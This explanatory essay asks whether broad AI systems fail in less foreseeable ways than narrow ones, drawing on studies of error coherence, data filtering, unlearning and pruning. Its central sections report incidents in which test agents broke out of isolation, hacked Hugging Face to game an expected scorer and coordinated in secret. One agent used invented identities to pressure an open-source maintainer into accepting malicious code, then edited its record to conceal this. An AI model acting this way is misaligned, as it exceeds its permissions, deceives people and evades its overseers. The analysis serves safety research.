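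The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were less coherent on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still less coherent in attempts with longer reasoning than usual, though these attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

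As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. A model's random error can shrink even as it becomes a larger share of the total error. For example, if the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the incoherent share rises from 50% to 80%, the random part falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

A consistent error is easy to foresee once someone has found it, but an inconsistent one is harder to catch because the model may pass a test today and fail the same test tomorrow. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to about a tenth of that of a single answer. But averaging can't help once an agent has already acted, for example by deleting a file.

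Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments used tasks with a clear target, and they think developers had not rewarded the wrong thing on these tasks. They expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if developers do reward the wrong thing. The hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness failed in this way.

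They also suggest that as a model gains broader abilities and can do more things, it may become harder to keep all its behaviour directed at one objective. They didn't test this. Their experiments varied reasoning length, task difficulty and model size.

### Strange intelligence

Whether an error surprises people also depends on what they expected. Most people assume that someone who can prove a difficult theorem can also count the letters in a word, because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI abilities don't follow these combinations. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others, and sometimes to combine brilliance with bizarre mistakes in a single domain.

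One paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. It concludes that no single number can rank all intelligent systems, because there are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. People find one another's strengths and weaknesses familiar because they have similar brains and lives. AI systems have a different structure and history, so we should expect even the most capable ones to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious to us.

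On this view, a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on one kind of test doesn't show that a system has broad ability, either.

An error that seems strange to people may still be predictable. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Someone who knew those features could predict the error.

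Narrow systems can also fail in unforeseen ways. KataGo, which only plays Go, misjudges large rings of stones. But breadth may lead people to make more false assumptions about what a system can do. A user who has seen an assistant handle a difficult legal question well may trust it with a simple calculation, while nobody assumes that a chess program can do arithmetic.

The thesis is difficult to test because almost any uneven pattern of ability would fit it. Even if it is true, human judgement is still useful. In the 2024 study of 32 models, people's sense of difficulty helped predict where most of the models would go wrong, so AI intelligence is not entirely strange.

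### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would vary a system's breadth while holding its capability fixed. Researchers could train small models from scratch on 5, 10 or 20 domains, including the same five in every training set, and stop training each model when it reached the same characteristic curve on those five. Matching average scores would not be enough, since agents A and B have the same average but fail quite differently.

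Every model would need the same tools, supervision and number of requests. The researchers should also choose the extra domains at random. Otherwise, a broader model might look riskier only because its extra domain was medicine instead of chess.

Before the tests, each model's developers would have a fixed number of hours to list where they expected it to fail. A separate team would then look for failures, including ones that combine two domains. The researchers could compare how often models of each breadth failed in at least one domain, how often they failed on identical requests in the shared domains, and what share of the failures the developers had predicted.

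The experiment would need about 2,300 requests per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also need to train several models of each breadth, because two models can behave differently even with the same training data.

Holding capability fixed would be even harder. A model trained on 20 domains may need more data or a larger network to match a five-domain model on the tasks they share, and either could change how it fails. Researchers could keep model size equal in one version of the experiment and the amount of training equal in another, then check whether the results agree.

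Researchers could also give testers a fixed menu of requests in one condition and let them type anything in another. This would help separate the effect of the number of domains from the effect of open-ended requests, which may well matter more. Small models trained on artificial tasks might not behave like commercial assistants, but their designers could know exactly how many domains each one had learned.

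## What have general-purpose agents done that their developers did not foresee?

Without a controlled comparison of broad and narrow systems, the next best evidence is what broad systems have done. Two incidents from July 2026 have unusually detailed records. In both, general-purpose models working as agents in tests of their hacking ability took action against organisations or people unconnected to the tests.

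### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, on machines cut off from the internet.

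The agents got past these barriers and began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. They then gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with this test or a similar one, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

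OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. About 95% of those that did were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

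METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they expected to face. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the flags. Early accounts, such as one by Fortune (2026), said instead that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation.

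Nobody would have guessed that plan from reading the test, but OpenAI had had several warnings that its agents might break out. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to break into the shared service to get online. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing protein file. Later that month, agents used strangers' Hugging Face login tokens, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission.

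On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, though the leaders responsible for handling incidents still hadn't understood why the messages mattered.

OpenAI therefore knew enough to guard against another escape. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents was harder to predict.

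### Pressure on a software maintainer

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

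AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

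Of the ten affected runs, nine used Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. None of the 44 runs that used the other five models was affected. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent failures.

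AISI wrote in August that it couldn't be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments AISI has since run on this question. In simulated copies of the original test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI's researchers then edited the agent's summary of its progress to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not reduce the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A sincere but mistaken belief that the test was fictional is therefore a poor explanation for much of the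 behaviour.

### Rival causes

All the models known to have taken part were general-purpose, so breadth could have contributed to both incidents. But the tests also created other conditions that might explain what happened:

| Condition | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or impossible tasks | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Wrong instructions made some runs look impossible |
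| Developers' hacking filters | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open |
| Human approval of each step | No | No |
| Limits in the instructions | Use only the specified flaw | No explicit limits on internet use or deceiving people |

There is good evidence that impossible tasks contribute to this behaviour. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of OpenAI's test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI also thinks that near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. But some of its agents broke rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

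There is also good evidence that missing safeguards mattered. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The models covered as many domains as before, so breadth can't account for the difference. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models. METR didn't test the hacking filters, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

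In AISI's case, the agent needed internet access to cause the harm, because it couldn't have contacted the maintainer without it. At OpenAI, the agents gained access by exploiting previously unknown flaws, so their access was partly a result of their capability. AISI's account suggests that capability mattered in its case too. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

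Autonomy gave the agents time to act on their plans. Many of OpenAI's agents ran for days, and the longer they could spend reasoning, the more likely they were to join the message board. If a person had been approving each of the Mythos 5 agent's messages, they could have stopped it when it first used a false identity. Experiments by the security company Irregular also linked unprompted hacking by agents to autonomy, obstacles and feedback between agents.

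These conditions don't explain why models behaved so differently in the same test. Anthropic replayed the GitHub incident with several models, starting each from the same point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Mythos 5 may be somewhat broader than the others, but a gap that large between general-purpose models suggests that something besides breadth contributed, possibly capability or training. Greater capability doesn't seem to make such attacks inevitable, because newer models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

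Breadth is most plausible as a cause in OpenAI's account of how it trained its research model. The company had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible, and the model sometimes earned a reward for getting around the obstacle. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social-media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time that way.

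OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during part of the training. If agents practised it on spreadsheets and social-media posts and then used it in a hacking test, the habit spread from one domain to another, much as faults do in emergent misalignment. OpenAI similarly suspects that the improvised message boards developed from training with an official collaboration tool.

A system trained only on hacking couldn't have picked up the habit from spreadsheet work, but it could have learned it from impossible hacking tasks. The explanation also relies on OpenAI's own analysis. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

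Neither OpenAI nor AISI lists breadth among the causes. This is weak evidence that breadth is not a cause, because neither had a narrow agent to compare with the others and so could not have seen its effect.

### Skills from outside the task

An agent's breadth of competence may have less effect on whether it breaks its limits than on what it can do afterwards. Most of what the agents did to Hugging Face was hacking, the domain in which OpenAI was testing them. An equally skilled hacking agent with no other abilities might have taken most of the same steps.

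The pressure on the maintainer is different because it required skill at persuading people as well as at finding flaws in software. Finding flaws involves working with code until an attack runs, while persuasion depends on a stranger's replies and succeeds when that person agrees. A program competent only at finding software flaws couldn't have invented several people and written convincing messages from them. Breadth therefore made a further kind of harm possible in what was supposed to be a technical exercise. AISI had allowed internet access for downloading tools, and hadn't anticipated that an agent would use it to target real people.

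Whether the agent left its domain depends on how we count domains. Human hackers often trick people, so deception could reasonably count as part of hacking. But then a hacking agent would need to write well and understand what makes people trust each other, so it would not be very narrow.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also used skills other than hacking. They wrote handover notes, assigned work and settled who was responsible for what. Some pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. One argued that the agent it was recruiting had no score left to lose, while its help could save hundreds. METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. General skill with language may have made the attack larger,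 even if it had nothing to do with why the first agent tried to cheat.

### The trouble with counting incidents

It is hard to compare the number of incidents involving general-purpose systems with the number involving narrow ones, because even a single incident can be counted in several ways. AISI's case could count as one faulty test, ten runs or 19 actions, and the Hugging Face attack as one break-in or 700 misbehaving agents. Those 700 agents did not act independently. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it after reading about it there.

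The public record is also incomplete. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the figure is right, though, public reports left out about two-thirds of the incidents.

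Developers also find more incidents when they look harder. OpenAI discovered other examples of cheating only when it searched the records of millions of past runs, and AISI began auditing its old evaluations for behaviour it might have overlooked. Suppose a general-purpose agent and a narrow one both misbehave once in 10,000 runs. If people run the general agent a million times and notice half of its failures, they will know of about 50. If they run the narrow agent 10,000 times and notice a tenth of its failures, they will probably know of none. The general agent would look far more dangerous, although the two are equally reliable. Reporting rules can instead make narrow systems look worse, since Waymo must file its recalls with a public regulator and most software companies have no such duty.

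Companies also give general-purpose agents web browsers, passwords and the ability to run code, because the agents can use them for many kinds of work. A chess program has no use for any of these, so its clean record is little evidence of what it would do with them. AISI and OpenAI had removed safeguards to see the most their agents could do, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI reported no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

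No narrow agent of equal skill is known to have taken the same tests, with the same impossible tasks and the same amount of time. If such an agent broke out as often as OpenAI's did, breadth would not be needed to explain the escape. Such an agent may be hard to build, because finding flaws in software involves reading code, manuals and research papers, and a system that reads those well can probably do many other things.

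## Does restricting a system's domains make it safer?

A program that can hack and do nothing else may be hard to build, but developers can narrow a system in other ways. They can limit where people use it, train it on a single kind of work, keep dangerous subjects out of its training, or divide the work among many narrow systems.

### Limiting where a system is used

Companies limit a self-driving car to an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A level 4 car must also be able to stop safely without a person's help if conditions move outside those limits, for example if thick fog comes down during a trip.

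These limits make testing easier. If a company restricts four of the ten features in the earlier road-scene example to two values each, for instance by driving only in dry weather or light rain, the number of combinations falls from nearly ten million to about 250,000.

However, developers can only set limits on conditions they have thought of. Uber's fatal crash happened in good conditions on a familiar route, so sensible limits on weather, lighting or route would not have prevented it. The company or the car also has to notice when conditions have changed. Waymo could keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, but roadworks can appear on a motorway overnight. Once Waymo withdrew from motorways altogether, its cars could no longer drive into closed lanes there, but its passengers lost the fastest routes.

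A company can restrict a general-purpose model in a similar way, by telling it to answer only questions about parking permits and by blocking other requests. The model will then give few off-topic answers, partly because most visitors to a parking website ask about parking anyway. But it can still write malware or give medical advice if someone bypasses the restriction. Fine-tuning it on parking questions wouldn't reliably remove those abilities, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can even change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

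An agent may also use its other abilities without being asked. AISI had given one narrow job to the agent that pressured a software maintainer, but the model still had all its other skills.

### Training a narrow system from the start

KataGo can't give bad medical advice, because its training included nothing about medicine. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when developers can build a strong system by training it only on a narrow domain, and found that some narrow skills are very hard to learn without broader training.

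The experiment used small neural networks and a set of artificial tasks. Each network received a string of 64 ones and zeros and had to determine whether certain positions held an odd or even number of ones, without being given the positions. Each of the four easy tasks used its own four positions, and the hard task used all 16. A few extra digits indicated which task the network was doing.

A learner gets almost no feedback from partial progress on the hard task. Changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the right answer, so a network that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

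Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. They suggest that these networks learned the four easy tasks first and then combined the answers, which turns a problem with 16 digits into one with four.

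If real skills build on one another in this way, a system may need broad training even to do a narrow job well. A program that repairs software, for example, might first have to learn enough English to understand users' complaints. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. KataGo became stronger than any human player by learning only Go. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

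### Cutting a general model down

When a skill needs broad training, developers could train a general model and then remove what they don't want. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, pruning and distillation. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that matter least for the chosen task, then retrains the rest to repair the damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs on that task.

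Pruning worked better than distillation. In one test, networks had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruned networks generally needed fewer training examples to reach that level than distilled networks of the same size, and they could also be smaller. Distilled networks couldn't consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons in their inner layers.

In another test, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise in Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted Python code better than models that were distilled or trained from scratch. This comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the general model in the first place.

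Pruning a model may not narrow its abilities much. Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether their pruned Python models had lost their other abilities. They also found that, after some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Knowledge of Python is probably spread through much of the model and mixed with everything else, so a developer can't simply find and cut out the parts that deal with chemistry.

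The researchers checked for unwanted skills in networks trained on the artificial task. After pruning a network to keep one hard task, they could often restore some of its performance on another with a little retraining. If they had first trained the network with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons, retraining no longer restored that performance, however much they pruned. This is encouraging, but these networks had only two hard tasks to separate.

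Whether the same approach could work for a powerful model depends partly on why such models are capable. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer only the ones they want. If its abilities instead come from a single general problem-solving method, it may be difficult to build an equally strong narrow system.

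### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers can also build a broad model that lacks knowledge of a few dangerous subjects. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the filters around it and train it to stop refusing.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model by filtering its training text. They had a language model list suspicious terms, then searched the text for documents containing at least two of them. In the stricter version, they removed all of these documents, which made up 8–10% of the total. In a looser version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

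The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology, and no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added after initial training.

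That is a large improvement, but it may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing time. They assume the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, and either could be harder to get than the money.

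Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in models that learn patterns in proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

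These protein models are narrow by most standards, yet Maiwald and colleagues think people could misuse them to help design dangerous pathogens. Confining a model to one scientific field evidently doesn't remove the need for restrictions within that field.

More precise filtering has a stronger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

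The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found that training to refuse medical questions worked better on filtered models than on an unfiltered one, which counts against the worry that a model might be unable to refuse dangerous requests on a subject it knows nothing about.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. At regular intervals during a model's main training, they adjusted it to make it worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a 20-fold increase, but still only about 0.01% of the amount of text used in main training. The model also got worse at biology questions,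 though much less than at medical ones.

The 2 million tokens can't be compared directly with the 300 million in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether theirs could answer questions about hazards. The models also differed in size. How durable filtering looks depends heavily on how researchers decide that a model has recovered the knowledge.

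Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included the relevant passage, as it might if they could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. But none of their defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

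A more basic weakness of filtering as protection against unforeseen behaviour is that somebody has to decide in advance what is dangerous. OpenAI suspects that its research model learned to get round barriers partly from everyday tasks that were impossible to complete, and nobody would think to filter out ordinary work such as spreadsheets. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

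*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several related open questions. Researchers don't yet know how well filtering works when harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, as in attacking and defending computer networks. They also don't know whether removing data from one domain does substantial damage in another, or whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter has classified as harmless.

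### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model, so that developers don't have to train a new one. To check whether the knowledge is gone, researchers retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. If the model also recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, the method had hidden them without deleting them.

Knowledge removed by unlearning usually comes back after retraining. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) compared unlearned models with the original model after giving both the same retraining. On knowledge from the original training, the unlearned models reached more than 88% of the original model's accuracy.

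Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. They found that unlearning mainly changes a few strong patterns in a model's internal activity, which many different texts share. Retraining on some of those texts therefore reverses the change for the others too. Their own method concentrates the changes in weaker patterns, which are harder to restore. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about hacking:

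| Version of the model | General knowledge | Hacking questions | Hacking questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 57.6% | not tested |
| Standard unlearning | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Most resistant new version | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Retraining undid nearly all of the standard method's effect on hacking, and the method also removed a good deal of the model's general knowledge. The new version, which builds on two earlier techniques, largely avoided both problems. An attacker with more data or a different form of training might still undo more of its effect than Xiao and colleagues did.

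Even people with no bad intentions can undo unlearning, because fine-tuning on an unrelated subject sometimes brings the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues saw this with circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge, since the encyclopedia text didn't teach it.

### Leaving out people

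Some AI safety researchers have suggested limiting what a system knows about people. A system could know a great deal about physics or engineering without a detailed model of how humans think. It would struggle to deceive or manipulate anyone, and it couldn't easily work out what its testers hoped to see. The agent that pressured the software maintainer relied on knowledge of people.

The same knowledge is useful for safety, however. Beren Millidge expects AI systems to learn human values partly because people write about them so often. A system with no knowledge of people would not learn these values. It might design an efficient heater without accounting for the risk that a toddler could touch it. Its developers would have to anticipate such problems themselves, which is hard for a system with many uses.

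It would also be difficult to keep the knowledge out. Novels, emails and code comments are full of evidence about how people think. A programming assistant that takes instructions in English probably has to be trained on text like this, although AlphaFold does not.

### Many narrow systems in place of one

Michaud and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, for the idea that many narrow tools could replace one general system. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and together they would cover most of what people want from AI. Michaud and colleagues argue that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate independently in the world, so people would be less likely to lose control of a collection of narrow systems.

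The arrangement would help with testing, because each service would have its own standard of success. If the services shared no underlying model, a fault that one learned in training couldn't spread to the others through shared parameters. Engineers could also check results passing between services.

But services that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people can break some harmful tasks into steps that each look harmless. Suppose one service lists a company's staff, another writes a friendly email and a third copies the design of a login page. Each task is legitimate, but a thief could combine the results to steal passwords. A single assistant that saw all three requests might recognise the fraud, whereas none of the separate services has enough information to recognise it.

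Combinations can also go wrong without a malicious user, as Waymo's two sensible rules about school buses did. Services built by different companies could easily conflict in the same way, and there might be no single developer responsible for finding the conflicts.

Someone also has to divide each large job among the services and combine the results. A person could do this, but slowly. An AI system that did it would need to know a fair amount about every service it used, which would bring back much of the breadth that the arrangement was meant to avoid. Allowing the system only to propose plans for people to approve would make it safer, but that would limit its autonomy rather than its domains.

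Another objection is that narrow agents might collude. Suppose one agent writes code, another checks it, and training rewards both whenever the code passes. The checker could learn to approve everything, even if neither agent planned this or knew about anything except programming.

The Hugging Face attack shows that attempts to keep agents separate can fail, but those agents were general-purpose and used language to recruit one another. Narrow programs that pass each other only a few numbers would have much less opportunity to cooperate in ways nobody intended.

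### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

According to the *Singapore Consensus*, risks generally increase with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence (how well it performs in a domain), and systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at predicting protein shapes but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that drove better than any person would have autonomy and intelligence but not generality, so the *Singapore Consensus* expects it to pose "a negligible loss-of-control risk".

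Low generality is plausibly good evidence that a system won't escape human control. A car that can only drive couldn't persuade its owners not to switch it off, copy itself to another computer or earn money to pay for its own repairs. But low generality is weak evidence that a system won't hurt anyone, because a system can do serious harm while people remain able to switch it off. Uber's car was far from general, and it killed a pedestrian. The drug-discovery model had little generality or autonomy, yet its users could easily turn it to designing poisons.

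The *Singapore Consensus* illustrates its view with examples and doesn't measure how much each property contributes to risk. It suggests reducing autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment, generality by unlearning, and intelligence by using weaker systems for jobs that don't need a strong one. If autonomy contributes most to the danger in a given case, it may be better to restrict what a broad system can do than what it knows.

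*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions specialised knowledge as one way to reduce risk, along with limits on an agent's actions and on how far ahead it can plan. But the paper mainly proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would keep its breadth but not pursue goals. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely various events are.

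People could use such a system to check an agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. To do this for a general-purpose agent, it would probably need to know about as many domains as the agent does. The paper describes a research plan, so it can't show whether the system would work or stay free of goals.

### What narrow systems cost

The main economic objection to narrow systems is that broad ones are more useful. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any domain today are general ones, and that most specialised models are general models with extra fine-tuning. A company that trains one broad model can sell it to lawyers, programmers and schools, and spread the cost of training over all of them. If it built only narrow systems, it might lose those customers to a competitor that built broad ones.

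One reply is that many jobs don't need so much breadth. A coding assistant has little use for Roman history or recipes, and a smaller model without that knowledge could be cheaper to run. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that people often ask chat systems simple questions that don't require the most powerful models. Dobbe prefers simpler models in safety-critical work, which is another reason to avoid unneeded breadth. The cost argument is strongest where a company does the same job a very large number of times, because a small saving on each use can then pay for a separate model.

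Another reply is that removing a dangerous subject need not make a model much less useful. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took little compute and did not measurably affect unrelated knowledge. The model would be less useful to biologists who legitimately need the missing information, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give it to trusted users through a separate database. Maiwald and colleagues describe research on confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. Developers could then remove that part from the public version and keep it in a version for approved users.

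These replies support leaving a few subjects out of a broad model more strongly than they support replacing it with narrow ones. Someone who wants help with a tax return, a letter to a landlord and a child's homework will probably choose one assistant over three.

Restricting a system's domains can also reduce safety, because separate programs would miss benefits like the one that spread from health to programming in OpenAI's experiment. A robot that had learned only to clean would be easier to test than one that could also cook and look after children, but it would still need to recognize what is unsafe to leave within a child's reach.
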